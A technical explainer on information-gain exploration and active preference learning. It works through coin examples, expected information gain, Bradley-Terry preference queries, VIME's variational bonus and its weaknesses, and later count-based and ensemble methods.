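# Information-gain exploration in reinforcement learning and active preference learning

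## What does it mean to measure how much an observation will teach?

Information-gain exploration and active preference learning are families of machine learning methods in which a system chooses its next step by estimating how much the result will change its beliefs about something it does not yet know. In information-gain exploration, the unknown is how an environment behaves. An agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, earns extra reward for actions that improve its predictions of what happens next. The standard example is *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen et al., 2016). In active preference learning, the unknown is what a person wants, and the system looks for the questions whose answers will reveal most about it. Both families are based on a quantity that Lindley (1956) defined in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, a paper about designing scientific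 experiments.

### Two coins

Suppose a learner has two coins. It knows that the first is fair and that the second has the same face on both sides, but it doesn't know which face, so it gives "two-headed" and "two-tailed" a probability of one half each. A prior is a probability distribution like this one, over an unknown quantity before any data are seen. The prior for the first coin puts all the probability on "fair". For either coin, the learner gives heads a probability of one half on the first toss.

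Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, where one bit is about 0.69 nats. An outcome that is certain has zero entropy and a toss at even odds has one bit, so by this measure the two coins are equally unpredictable.

Now both coins land heads. The learner revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, where θ stands for the unknown and y for the observation:

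p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / p(y)

The result is the posterior, the learner's distribution over the unknown after the data so far. For the fair coin the posterior is the same as the prior. For the trick coin, heads rules out "two-tailed" and all the probability moves to "two-headed". The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence scores the size of that move:

KL(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ p(θ | y) log [ p(θ | y) / p(θ) ]

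This quantity, the information gain of the toss, is zero for the fair coin and log₂(1 / 0.5), or one bit, for the trick coin. A learner that sought whatever it predicted worst would have no reason to start with the trick coin. After one toss of each, it would choose the fair coin forever, because the trick coin's outcome would be certain and the fair coin would still have its full bit of entropy.

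*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives a version of the same pair with unequal probabilities. One agent is certain that a coin lands heads with probability 2/3. Another believes that the coin either always lands heads (probability 2/3) or always lands tails (probability 1/3). They make the same forecast for any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, and the second gives it 1 in 3. Only predictions for several tosses together show how much an agent could learn from the coin.

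One could also score a toss by the drop in the entropy of the learner's beliefs about θ. This also gives one bit for the trick coin, but the two scores can differ on a single observation. Suppose a learner is 90% sure that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and otherwise believes that it lands tails nine times in ten. If a toss lands tails, the learner now finds the two possibilities equally likely. The entropy of its beliefs has risen from 0.47 bits to 1, so the drop is negative even though the learner has learned something. The KL divergence is 0.74 bits. Lindley's measure uses the difference in entropies and VIME uses the KL divergence, but the two are equal when averaged over the possible outcomes.

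### Expected information gain and its two forms

A choice has to come before its result, so the learner cannot rank its options by the gain itself. It can rank them by the average. Let x be the thing to choose (an experiment, an action, a question) and y the observation that follows. The expected information gain is the current entropy of θ minus the entropy the learner expects to have left:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | y, x) ]

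Here E is the average over the observations the learner thinks possible, each with its predicted probability. The same quantity has a second form, which concerns the observation and never mentions the entropy of θ:

EIG(x) = H(y | x) − E[ H(y | θ, x) ]

This time the average is over θ. The expected information gain is the entropy of the predicted observation minus the entropy it would still have, on average, if the learner knew the true θ.

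A derivation in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) goes from one to the other in a few lines. Averaging the posterior over all possible observations gives back the prior, which allows one to write both entropies in the first form as a single average over pairs of θ and y:

EIG(x) = E[ log p(θ | y, x) − log p(θ) ]

This is also the average KL divergence from prior to posterior. Bayes' rule states that p(θ | y, x) / p(θ) equals p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x), so the difference of logarithms can change its subject from θ to y:

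EIG(x) = E[ log p(y | θ, x) − log p(y | x) ]

The first term averages to minus the entropy that remains in the observation given θ, and the second to the entropy of the predicted observation. Their sum is the second form. This quantity is the mutual information between y and θ, and it is symmetric, meaning that y carries as much information about θ as θ does about y. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) cautions that this symmetry belongs to Shannon's measure, and that the two readings can differ under more general measures of information.

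A third coin makes the equality easy to check. It is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so the learner predicts heads with probability 3/4. In the first form, the entropy of θ starts at 1 bit. Tails would show that the coin is fair and leave zero bits. Heads would raise the probability that it is two-headed to 2/3 and leave 0.92 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 3/4 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits, so the expected gain is 0.31 bits. In the second form, the predicted toss has 0.81 bits of entropy. The toss would have 1 bit if the coin were known to be fair and none if it were known to be two-headed, which averages to 0.5 bits. The difference is again 0.31 bits.

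The choice of form hardly matters for a coin, but it matters a great deal for a large model. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) explains why. The first form needs the entropy of a distribution over what may be thousands of parameters, and estimates of such entropies from samples tend to be biased. It also needs a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question, so 1,000 yes-or-no questions would take 2,000 hypothetical updates. The second form needs only the current posterior, and its entropies are over the answer, which has just two possible values for a yes-or-no question. To compute it, a program draws a set of parameter values from the posterior, averages their predictions, takes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. The score is high when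 each sampled value gives a confident prediction but the predictions conflict. This method still requires a posterior to sample from, and obtaining one is the hard part for neural networks.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The second form splits the learner's uncertainty about an observation into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can remove it. For the three coins, in bits:

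| Coin | Entropy of the next toss | Average entropy given θ (aleatoric) | Expected information gain (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair or two-headed | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

Most real cases resemble the bottom row. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin you have just received and flipped a few times. You are unsure of its bias, and you would be unsure of the next flip even if you knew the bias exactly. More flips reduce the first uncertainty but not the second. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes how, in the limit, a learner flipping a fair coin becomes fully aware that its remaining uncertainty is due only to chance.

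In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) question this split, arguing that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. They also note that the expected information gain from one more observation is only an estimate of how far predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data, and can be a very poor one. They prefer to interpret expected information gain as roughly the short-run reduction in uncertainty about the parameters, which is still a useful guide to what data to collect.

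The other criticism concerns the phrase "more data". Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample that in effect uses the first two coins. The learner must predict the trick coin, but all its training data are tosses of the fair coin. Its uncertainty about the trick coin is one bit, all of it epistemic by the formula. A million more tosses of the fair coin would not reduce that uncertainty, but a single toss of the trick coin would remove it. Young concludes that whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on which data the learner can collect. That seems right, and it is a large part of the case for letting a learner choose its own observations.

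### Learning by acting

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment (the position and speed of a car, for instance), takes an action, and receives a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, usually with some randomness. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a run, often giving later rewards less weight. At first the agent does not know the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities that a given state and action will lead to each possible new state. Many agents therefore learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.

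Exploration becomes a problem when reward is rare. In one of the tasks that Houthooft and colleagues used, a car gets a reward of 1 when it escapes from a valley and nothing before that, so the agent has no signal to learn from until its first escape, and random actions may never get it out. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that, in principle, one can solve the problem exactly by treating the agent's beliefs about the dynamics as part of the state and finding the best policy for that enlarged problem. That policy explores as much as is worthwhile, but nobody can compute it except for small problems.

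Intrinsic reward is a substitute that requires less computation. The agent computes its own reward, in this case for learning something, and adds it to the task's reward with a weight that sets how strongly the agent favors exploration. Expected information gain can serve as this intrinsic reward without any change to the formula, with θ as the parameters of the dynamics model, x as the action, and y as the next state.

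### Learning by asking

People often can't write down a reward for the behaviour they want, but they recognise that behaviour when they see it. In a preference query, a person compares two or more options, such as two short clips of a robot or two answers from a chatbot, and says which is best. The system uses these replies to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how much the person values a behaviour or response. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the usual cycle of collecting comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour, fitting the reward model to them, training the policy on that model, and repeating.

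The link between rewards and replies is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the chance that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / ( exp r(A) + exp r(B) )

which depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). Equal rewards give 50%, an advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. *RENEW* (2026), which writes the formula out for pairs of behaviour segments, also allows a label of one half for a tie. Because adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction, comparisons can never pin down the absolute level of reward, a limit that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives in statistical terms.

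The model is a convenient simplification. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth, since two reasonable people may disagree and a labeller may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when the replies come from people with different tastes, a single fitted reward also implicitly sets a rule for combining their interests, and it can give them a reason to answer strategically.

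Still, with a formula for the replies, we can calculate a question's expected information gain just as we can for a coin toss. If the system knows that a person is indifferent between A and B, the reply is like a fair coin toss, with one bit of entropy but nothing to learn from it. Suppose instead that the system knows the person has a clear preference, an advantage of 3, but not which option they prefer. The two replies are again equally likely beforehand, but the expected information gain is now about 0.72 bits. This is less than the trick coin's full bit because, under Bradley-Terry, a person with this preference still picks the other option about one time in twenty.

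### The early history

Lindley had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, brought this approach to machine learning with three criteria for choosing the next measurement, depending on what the learner wants to know about. All three assume that the true hypothesis is among those under consideration, which MacKay thought might prove their main weakness. Cohn (1994), in *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, applied such methods to neural networks and judged them useful but "not a panacea", given the amount of computation they required. Research on artificial curiosity was meanwhile moving toward the same idea. According to Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, co-written by Jürgen Schmidhuber,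 a founder of that research, early curious agents were rewarded for prediction errors, later ones for the rate at which their errors shrank, and later ones still for expected information gain. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, combined the two approaches. Their agent counted how often each action led to each state, and its reward was the change in those estimated frequencies after each step, a stand-in for information gain that needs no prior or posterior. In a world of 100 states where only one had random outcomes, it came within about 1.5 nats of the environment's full entropy of 460.5 after 26 million steps, while random exploration took 1.6 billion. However, this world had everything worth learning in one place, and the agent was compared only with random exploration. In a smaller world of the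 same design, the curious agent was far behind the random one for the first several thousand steps, until it found where there was something to learn. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, supplied the Bayesian theory, proving that the best plan values an action by its own expected gain plus the expected gain available from wherever it leads. They tested this on two clusters of five states joined by a corridor of fifty. An agent that applied ordinary Q-learning (a running estimate of future reward for each action in each state) to its immediate information gain never left the first cluster, because moves along the corridor are predictable and soon gave it no reward. An agent that planned ahead using its current model crossed back and forth and learned fastest.

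To choose which questions to ask, Houlsby and colleagues applied the second form to Gaussian process classifiers, where the unknown is an entire function and the entropy in the first form is not well defined. They called the score Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. They then treated a preference between two items as a yes-or-no label on the pair, with a probability that depends only on the difference between the items' values, so the same classifier and score could choose preference queries. They assumed Gaussian noise, so their probability curve differs slightly in shape from Bradley-Terry's. Choosing the best set of questions is computationally intractable in general, so their method picks one question at a time. The score is still in use. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses it to decide which pair of variables to ask an expert about when the unknown is a diagram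 of causes and effects.

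## How does VIME turn information gain into a reward?

Storck and colleagues' curious agent could keep a count for every action in every state because its world had only 100 states. A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so a table of counts soon becomes too large to use. Houthooft and colleagues give the example of a simulated walker with 26 state and action variables, for which a table with only ten bins per variable would need 10²⁶ entries. Their method, Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME), replaces the table with a neural network that predicts the next state. The network has a probability distribution over its weights, and the agent's extra reward depends on how much each new observation changes that distribution.

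### From entropies to a reward

VIME starts from the reduction in entropy at each step, summed over a run:

Σ [ H(θ | history, a) − H(θ | history, a, s′) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, a for the action and s′ for the state that follows. Each term is the mutual information between s′ and θ, so the sum is the run's total expected information gain. Sun and colleagues had shown how to maximise this total exactly, but the cost of their algorithm grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. Houthooft and colleagues instead hand the gain from each step to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as part of its reward:

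r′ = r + η KL( p(θ | history, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | history) )

The task's reward is r, and η sets how much the agent explores. Here s′ is the state that actually followed the action, so the agent receives the realised gain rather than the expected gain over possible next states. The method relies on training over thousands of steps to average these gains, so that the policy responds to the reward an action typically brings.

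### A model with one weight

Suppose the whole dynamics model is a single weight θ with the prior N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent acts and observes y, which is θ plus noise that also has variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior has mean y/2 and variance 1/2, and the realised gain is

KL = ½ (ln 2 − ½) + y²/8 ≈ 0.097 + y²/8 nats

The information gain from observing y is about 0.097 + y²/8 nats, which is 0.10 for y = 0, 0.22 for y = 1 and 1.22 for y = 3. Before acting, the agent predicts y with a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 2, so y² averages 2 and the expected gain is 0.097 + 0.25, or about 0.35 nats. VIME uses the gain from the actual observation, so its reward for y = 1 is about 0.22.

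The entropy of the agent's beliefs falls by 0.35 nats whatever y is, because the posterior variance is always 1/2. If VIME had used the drop in entropy, as its opening formula suggests, every observation in this model would earn the same reward. With the KL divergence, more surprising observations earn larger rewards.

Averaging many realised gains does not quite give the expected gain either. Sun and colleagues average over the observations the agent itself predicts, and only that average equals the mutual information. Houthooft and colleagues write the average over the environment's true dynamics, which are what an agent meets in practice. If θ is really 0, then y² averages 1 and the reward averages 0.22. If θ is really 2, the reward averages 0.72. This departure from the derivation may even help, since it sends the agent to places where its prior was badly wrong.

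Another difficulty is that gains added up over time can exceed the gain measured from the original prior. Suppose the agent observes 1 and then −1. It earns 0.22 nats for the first observation and 0.29 for the second, 0.51 in all. Its final beliefs have mean 0 and variance 1/3 and are only 0.22 nats from the original prior, because the agent was rewarded for changing its mind and again for changing it back. Sun and colleagues had already pointed out that gains are additive only in expectation. They drew 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes and found that the sum of the one-step gains rose steadily while the total gain, measured from the prior, went up and down.

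Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a realised gain exists only "in retrospect", so an agent cannot use it to compare actions that it has not yet tried. The agent can use the expected gain instead, and the form of it that Houlsby and colleagues used for choosing questions needs no hypothetical posteriors. In the one-weight model, that form subtracts the entropy of a bell curve with variance 1 from the entropy of one with variance 2, which directly gives 0.35 nats. In July 2016, a user suggested this form in an issue on OpenAI's VIME code repository. The issue is still listed, and OpenAI has since archived the code. Later agents used the same form with ensembles of networks.

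### Approximating the posterior

Bayes' rule takes a line of algebra when there is only one weight. But its denominator is the probability of the next state averaged over every possible setting of the weights, and nobody can compute that integral for a neural network. Houthooft and colleagues used networks that were small by current standards. Their network for a simulated two-legged cheetah, with 20 state variables and 6 action variables, had two hidden layers of 64 units and about 7,000 weights.

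Their solution is variational inference. One chooses a family of simple distributions q(θ; φ), where φ is a list of adjustable numbers, and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. The distance to an unknown posterior seems just as hard to compute, but the following identity gets around the problem. With D for the data,

log p(D) = L(φ) + KL( q(θ; φ) ‖ p(θ | D) )

L(φ) = E[ log p(D | θ) ] − KL( q(θ; φ) ‖ p(θ) )

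where E is the average over weights drawn from q. The left side of the identity does not depend on φ, so any change that raises L must lower the distance to the posterior by the same amount. L itself contains only quantities that a program can estimate. Its first term is higher when the sampled weights predict the data well, and its second term penalises moving far from the prior. Because a KL divergence is never negative, L can never exceed log p(D), which is why it has the name variational lower bound.

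For the family of distributions, Houthooft and colleagues gave every weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation. The program draws ten sets of weights to estimate the first term of L. The researchers tested such a network on a toy problem with one input and one output. Its predictions were close together where it had training data and spread out elsewhere. Just before training step 10,000, they added data from outside the original range. The KL divergence jumped, then fell again as the network fitted the new points.

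Treating the weights as independent can make the approximate posterior inaccurate, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ each have the prior N(0, 1), and the agent measures their sum with noise of variance 1, as before. The measurement gives no information about their difference. In the exact posterior, the variance of the sum drops from 2 to 2/3, while the variance of the difference stays at 2. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this posterior. The best fit gives each weight a variance of 1/2, so the sum and the difference each have a variance of 1.

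Suppose the agent can now choose between repeating the measurement and measuring the difference. The exact expected gains are 0.26 nats for the repeat and 0.55 for the new measurement. Under the independent Gaussians, both are 0.35, so the agent has no reason to prefer the new measurement. A neural network's output depends on its weights mostly through combinations like these, so the problem is unlikely to be rare. The Gaussian approximation also weakens the link to the theory. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) explains that the average KL divergence equals the information gain for a learner that makes exact Bayesian updates, which VIME's learner does not make.

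### One step per observation

Even with a simple family, the reward requires a new set of beliefs after every transition, and a typical batch has 5,000 transitions. To find each one properly, a program would have to minimise

ℓ(φ) = KL( q(θ; φ) ‖ q(θ; φ_old) ) − E[ log p(s′ | history, a, θ) ]

from scratch. VIME takes a single second-order step toward the minimum. Such a step uses the gradient ∇, the direction in which ℓ changes fastest, and the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how ℓ curves. For the cheetah's network, with a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, a full Hessian would have about 200 million entries. Houthooft and colleagues keep only the curvature of the KL term. Because the Gaussians are independent, that part of the matrix is zero except on its diagonal, and the gain reduces to a sum over parameters:

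KL ≈ ½ λ² ∇ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ = ½ λ² Σ (gradient² / curvature)

The step size λ is set to 0.01. The curvature for the mean of a weight is one over the weight's variance, so for gradients of equal size, an observation produces a larger reward when the weight is more uncertain.

In the one-weight model, the formula works out to ½ λ² (y² + ½). It can be set beside the exact gain, in nats:

| Observation y | Exact gain | One-step estimate, λ = 1 | One-step estimate, λ = 0.01 |
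|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.097 | 0.25 | 0.000025 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.000075 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 4.75 | 0.000475 |

A full step overshoots because it ignores the curvature of the likelihood term. For y = 1, it moves the mean to 1, when the correct posterior mean is 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the estimated gain is far too small. The estimate keeps the three observations in the same order, but it gives the largest surprise 19 times the reward of the smallest, compared with 13 times under the exact gain. VIME's bonus therefore seems best read as a ranking of observations by how informative they are, since its magnitude is unreliable.

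NIPS 2016, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, published six reviews with the VIME paper, most of them favorable. However, one reviewer found the algorithm "relatively brittle" and doubted that computing the Hessian would be a good idea for any network whose Hessian was not diagonal.

### Dividing by the median

VIME divides the gain by a running average before adding it to the task's reward. To compute this average, it takes the median KL value of each trajectory and averages these medians over a fixed number of recent trajectories. The factor λ² cancels in the division, so its exact value hardly matters. The division also keeps the bonus on a steady scale as the raw gains shrink.

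But the raw gains should shrink as the agent learns. In the one-weight model, the expected gain from the nth observation is ½ ln((n + 1)/n), which is 0.35 nats for the first observation, 0.20 for the second and 0.005 for the hundredth. Caron and colleagues prove a general version for dynamics with additive noise. If the agent's posterior settles on the true dynamics, the exact information gain goes to zero, and the agent's value for each state converges to its value under the task's reward alone. They note that VIME came with no such analysis.

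A NIPS reviewer asked what happens after the model has converged. The reviewer argued that the divided bonus would at best be 1 everywhere and change nothing, and at worst be a ratio of two tiny numbers and therefore mostly noise. Another reviewer asked whether the undivided gain made learning unstable. In the published paper, Houthooft and colleagues answer that they care more about relative differences between samples than about absolute values, and that the division "accomplishes the same effect" because the variance of the KL divergence goes to zero once the model is fully learned. They report no experiment without the division.

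The one-weight model suggests that this answer is not enough, because the reviewer's worst case occurs in it. After many observations, the realised gain is close to e²/(2n), where e is the gap between the observation and the prediction. Its variance goes to zero, as the authors say, but dividing by the median cancels that decline because the standard deviation and the median both shrink in proportion to 1/n. Since e is by then almost entirely noise, the divided bonus keeps an average of about 2.2 and a standard deviation of about 3.1 however long the agent continues.

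The harm this does depends on the task. A bonus with the same average everywhere adds noise to learning but favours no action, unless the agent can affect how long a run lasts. The bonus is more likely to cause trouble when the agent has tried some actions more than others. Suppose it has taken one action 10,000 times and another 1,000 times. The raw gains are about 0.00005 and 0.0005 nats, both negligible. After division, the rarer action's bonus is still ten times the other's, and the more common action's is still around 2. The agent therefore still has an incentive to even out its experience long after it has learned nearly all it can.

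This makes another objection from the reviews harder to dismiss. A third reviewer imagined one action with a reward of exactly 10 and another with an uncertain reward of at most 9. An agent that seeks information will try the second action to resolve the uncertainty, even though the result cannot change which action is best. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the alternative the reviewer had in mind, in which the agent values information about its environment because it can use it to obtain more reward. With an exact bonus, the agent would eventually stop wasting trials this way, but VIME's division removes that guarantee.

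Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by dividing the bonus by its average size only when that average is above 1. This scales down large bonuses but still lets small ones fade.

### The full loop

With these pieces in place, VIME repeats the following cycle:

1. The agent runs its current policy until it has a batch of 5,000 steps, in runs of up to 500 steps each. It adds every transition to a pool that holds the latest 100,000.
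2. For each transition in the batch, the program estimates how far a one-step update would move the network's weights. It leaves the network itself unchanged.
3. It divides each estimate by the running median, multiplies it by η and adds it to the task's reward.
4. It trains the network on random samples from the pool by raising the variational lower bound, with 500 small updates of ten samples each.
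5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy using the new rewards.

The update that earns the reward is therefore hypothetical. The program measures it and discards it, and whatever the network retains comes from the training in step 4. Because no update is kept, the program can process them all in parallel. The reviewer who asked about convergence worried that errors would build up if each approximate posterior became the prior for the next. In step 4 the network instead trains against its original prior on a mixed pool of recent data, and Houthooft and colleagues say that the pool reduces this buildup. But the pool holds only the last twenty batches, so the network can forget places that the agent left long ago, and the bonus for visiting them can return.

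Another reviewer's main concern was that VIME trains a network to predict next states but doesn't use it to plan ahead, although model-based planning would have been a natural addition. The policy can still learn to cross uninformative states to reach an informative one, because reinforcement learning credits earlier actions with later rewards, but the agent has to reach the informative state by chance at least once. Houthooft and colleagues left planning with the learned model to future work.

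### Curiosity as compression

Schmidhuber had proposed another account of curiosity, in which the agent earns reward by getting better at compressing its own history. A model that predicts the data well allows a shorter description, because the description only has to record the prediction errors. Houthooft and colleagues show that this idea is nearly the same as theirs.

The negative of the lower bound, −L, is itself a description length: it combines the cost of describing the weights with the cost of describing the data given the weights. The compression improvement from a new observation is thus L under the new φ minus L under the old φ, both computed on the full history. By the identity for log p(D), this difference equals

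KL( q(θ; φ_old) ‖ p(θ | D) ) − KL( q(θ; φ_new) ‖ p(θ | D) )

If the new approximation is exact, the subtracted term is zero. This leaves the KL divergence between the old and new beliefs, with the arguments in the opposite order from VIME's reward.

The order matters when beliefs change a lot. For the one-weight model and y = 1, the compression version gives 0.40 nats where information gain gives 0.22. After 99 observations, the two scores for an observation one unit away from its prediction differ by only about 1%. Houthooft and colleagues saw no significant difference between the versions in their experiments. This is unsurprising because the two are nearly equal for small updates, and a second-order approximation such as VIME's gives the same value for both. The equivalence depends on the new approximation being exact. One reviewer also complained that the paper had not specified which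 kind of description length it meant.

### The original experiments

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks in which an agent must move a cart, a pendulum or a jointed body. They ran each configuration with 10 random seeds and reported the median, excluding the intrinsic reward from the score. The main comparison used three tasks with very sparse rewards. In MountainCar, the agent had to escape from a valley. In CartPoleSwingup, it earned a reward of 1 for having the pole upright, and in HalfCheetah, it earned the same reward for moving the cheetah more than five units forward.

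All the agents in this comparison learned with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. One baseline explored only by adding Gaussian noise to its actions, and it almost never reached the goal in any task. The other received the network's prediction error as its intrinsic reward and did not do well either. VIME reached the goal in most cases. A plot of the states visited in MountainCar shows why random noise fails. The noise baseline's states cluster tightly around the starting area, while VIME's spread out widely.

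In SwimmerGather, the hardest test, a two-link swimming robot has to collect "apples" and avoid "bombs" that it detects with a laser scanner. It must learn to swim before it can earn any reward, and no earlier method with simple exploration had made progress. VIME learned coherent swimming movements and began to score, a result its authors called promising. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the VIME curve for this task represents only 2 seeds, according to Achiam and Sastry, who obtained the original data from Houthooft.

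On tasks with more informative rewards, the benefit varied. Houthooft and colleagues paired VIME with two older algorithms, REINFORCE and ERWR, that tend to settle early on mediocre policies. VIME helped both avoid this on MountainCar and on a double pendulum. On CartPole, where following the reward leads to the best policy, better exploration was unnecessary. A reviewer pointed out that VIME made no significant difference to either algorithm on the swing-up task. To test whether any disturbance of the reward would help, Houthooft and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the rewards instead, and found no improvement.

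They also varied η on MountainCar. When it was too high, the agent explored at the expense of the task's reward, and when it was too low, VIME behaved like the baseline. A wide range of values in between worked for all three learning algorithms, though MountainCar is the simplest of the sparse-reward tasks.

Achiam and Sastry later tested the tasks themselves by giving agents a bonus from an untrained network with random weights. This bonus was enough to solve MountainCar, so success there is weak evidence for the value of modelling the dynamics, but it failed on most of the other tasks. They also note that the control tasks have deterministic dynamics. These experiments therefore could not test whether information gain keeps an agent from chasing noise, which is its main theoretical advantage over prediction error.

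### Cheaper bonuses

Achiam and Sastry proposed using surprisal, −log p(s′ | s, a), as the bonus, computed with an ordinary network that predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. This requires no distribution over weights. Their agents solved HalfCheetah faster than VIME and reached about the same median score on SwimmerGather, with more variation between runs. On CartPoleSwingup, their agents got stuck more often and had a lower median. Surprisal includes the squared prediction error but scales it by the predicted variance, and in their tests it clearly beat the plain error on the harder tasks. So the baseline in the VIME paper was probably a weak form of prediction-error bonus.

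Surprisal was also faster. On a laptop, 15 training iterations on HalfCheetah took 1 minute 51 seconds with no bonus, 3 minutes 23 seconds with surprisal and 6 minutes 21 seconds with VIME. VIME's bonus therefore added about three times as much time as surprisal's. VIME is slower because every reward needs a backward pass through the Bayesian network to obtain a gradient, while surprisal needs only a forward pass. *VASE* (2019) also gives this reason for VIME's slow training.

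A more striking challenge came within months from several of VIME's own authors. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, returned to counting, which the VIME paper had ruled out for continuous states. They avoided the enormous table by using SimHash, a method that gives similar states the same short code. It draws 32 random planes through the origin of the state space and records which side of each plane the state lies on. The result is a code of 32 bits, and the program stores counts only for codes that have occurred. The agent's bonus is

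β / √n

where n is the number of times the state's code has come up and β is a constant, 0.01 in these experiments. There is no dynamics model and no posterior, and the count ignores the action. Counting state-action pairs brought no significant improvement.

With 5 seeds per task, SimHash reached the goal in all four sparse environments. It did about as well as VIME on MountainCar and better on SwimmerGather, though VIME's SwimmerGather curve is thinly supported. On HalfCheetah, it found the reward but did not perform as well as VIME.

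Counts are related to information gain. In the one-weight model, the posterior's standard deviation after n observations is 1/√(n + 1), so a count bonus approximates the standard deviation, while the expected information gain is roughly half its square. Caron and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Bellemare and colleagues that interprets counts as the information gain of an agent that models how often it sees each observation. However, counts don't generalise through the dynamics. If the same physical law governs two regions, a good model can learn it in one, which reduces the expected gain in the other, but a count bonus still treats the second region as new.

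Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine (2017), in *EX2*, provide a wider comparison. Their own method trains classifiers to tell each visited state from the others and treats a state as novel if it is easy to tell apart. They list these mean scores, all with TRPO:

| Task | No bonus | VIME | Hashed counts | EX2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, sparse reward | 0 | 98.0 | 0.5 | 173.2 |
| SwimmerGather | 0 | 0.196 | 0.258 | 0.240 |
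| Finding a distant room in *Doom* | 0.250 | 0.443 | 0.331 | 0.788 |

VIME clearly helps in every row, though it is not the best method in any of them. On HalfCheetah, the gap between VIME and hashed counts is very large. Fu and colleagues did not run VIME on Atari games because it requires too much computation. Tang and colleagues used hashed counts on six Atari games and reported near state-of-the-art results on several.

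Modelling the dynamics and rewarding changes in the model led VIME's agents to rewards that random exploration almost never found, but the experiments do not show that information gain in particular was responsible. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) similarly describes the demonstrations as limited to simple environments and information gain as hard to estimate efficiently. Simple counts have also been used in training language models. *CDE* (2025) hashes a model's internal representation of each prompt and response, and adds a bonus of the same β/√n form when the resulting code is rare.

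## How do later agents estimate information gain with ensembles?

Most of VIME's successors replaced its slow Bayesian network with an ensemble of a few ordinary neural networks, often five, that each learn to predict the next state. The networks start from different random weights, and each usually trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. Their predictions end up close together where the agent has plenty of data, because they all have to fit the same facts, but can differ where it has little.

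Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, explain why an ensemble can stand in for a posterior. Each trained network has weights that fit the data, so those weights are far more probable than random ones, and even a few such networks may usefully represent what the agent should still consider possible. This argument makes the approximation plausible but does not prove it, because training does not sample networks in proportion to their posterior probability. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) nevertheless describes ensembles as a dominant tool for measuring epistemic uncertainty in high-dimensional problems. It aims to get the same estimate from a single network, because training several takes more computation.

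### A smaller Bayesian network

*Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (Barron, Ben Amor and Obst, 2018) was an early attempt to reduce VIME's computation by shrinking its Bayesian network. The paper's agents already had a second network that estimated future reward from the current state, and its last hidden layer condensed the state into 32 numbers. A linear Bayesian model learned to predict the next state's 32 numbers from the current ones and the action, and the agents computed VIME's bonus from that model. For a simulated walker with 22 state variables, one estimate of the training loss took 14,080 multiplications, compared with 26,240 for a VIME network, and the difference grows with the number of state variables.

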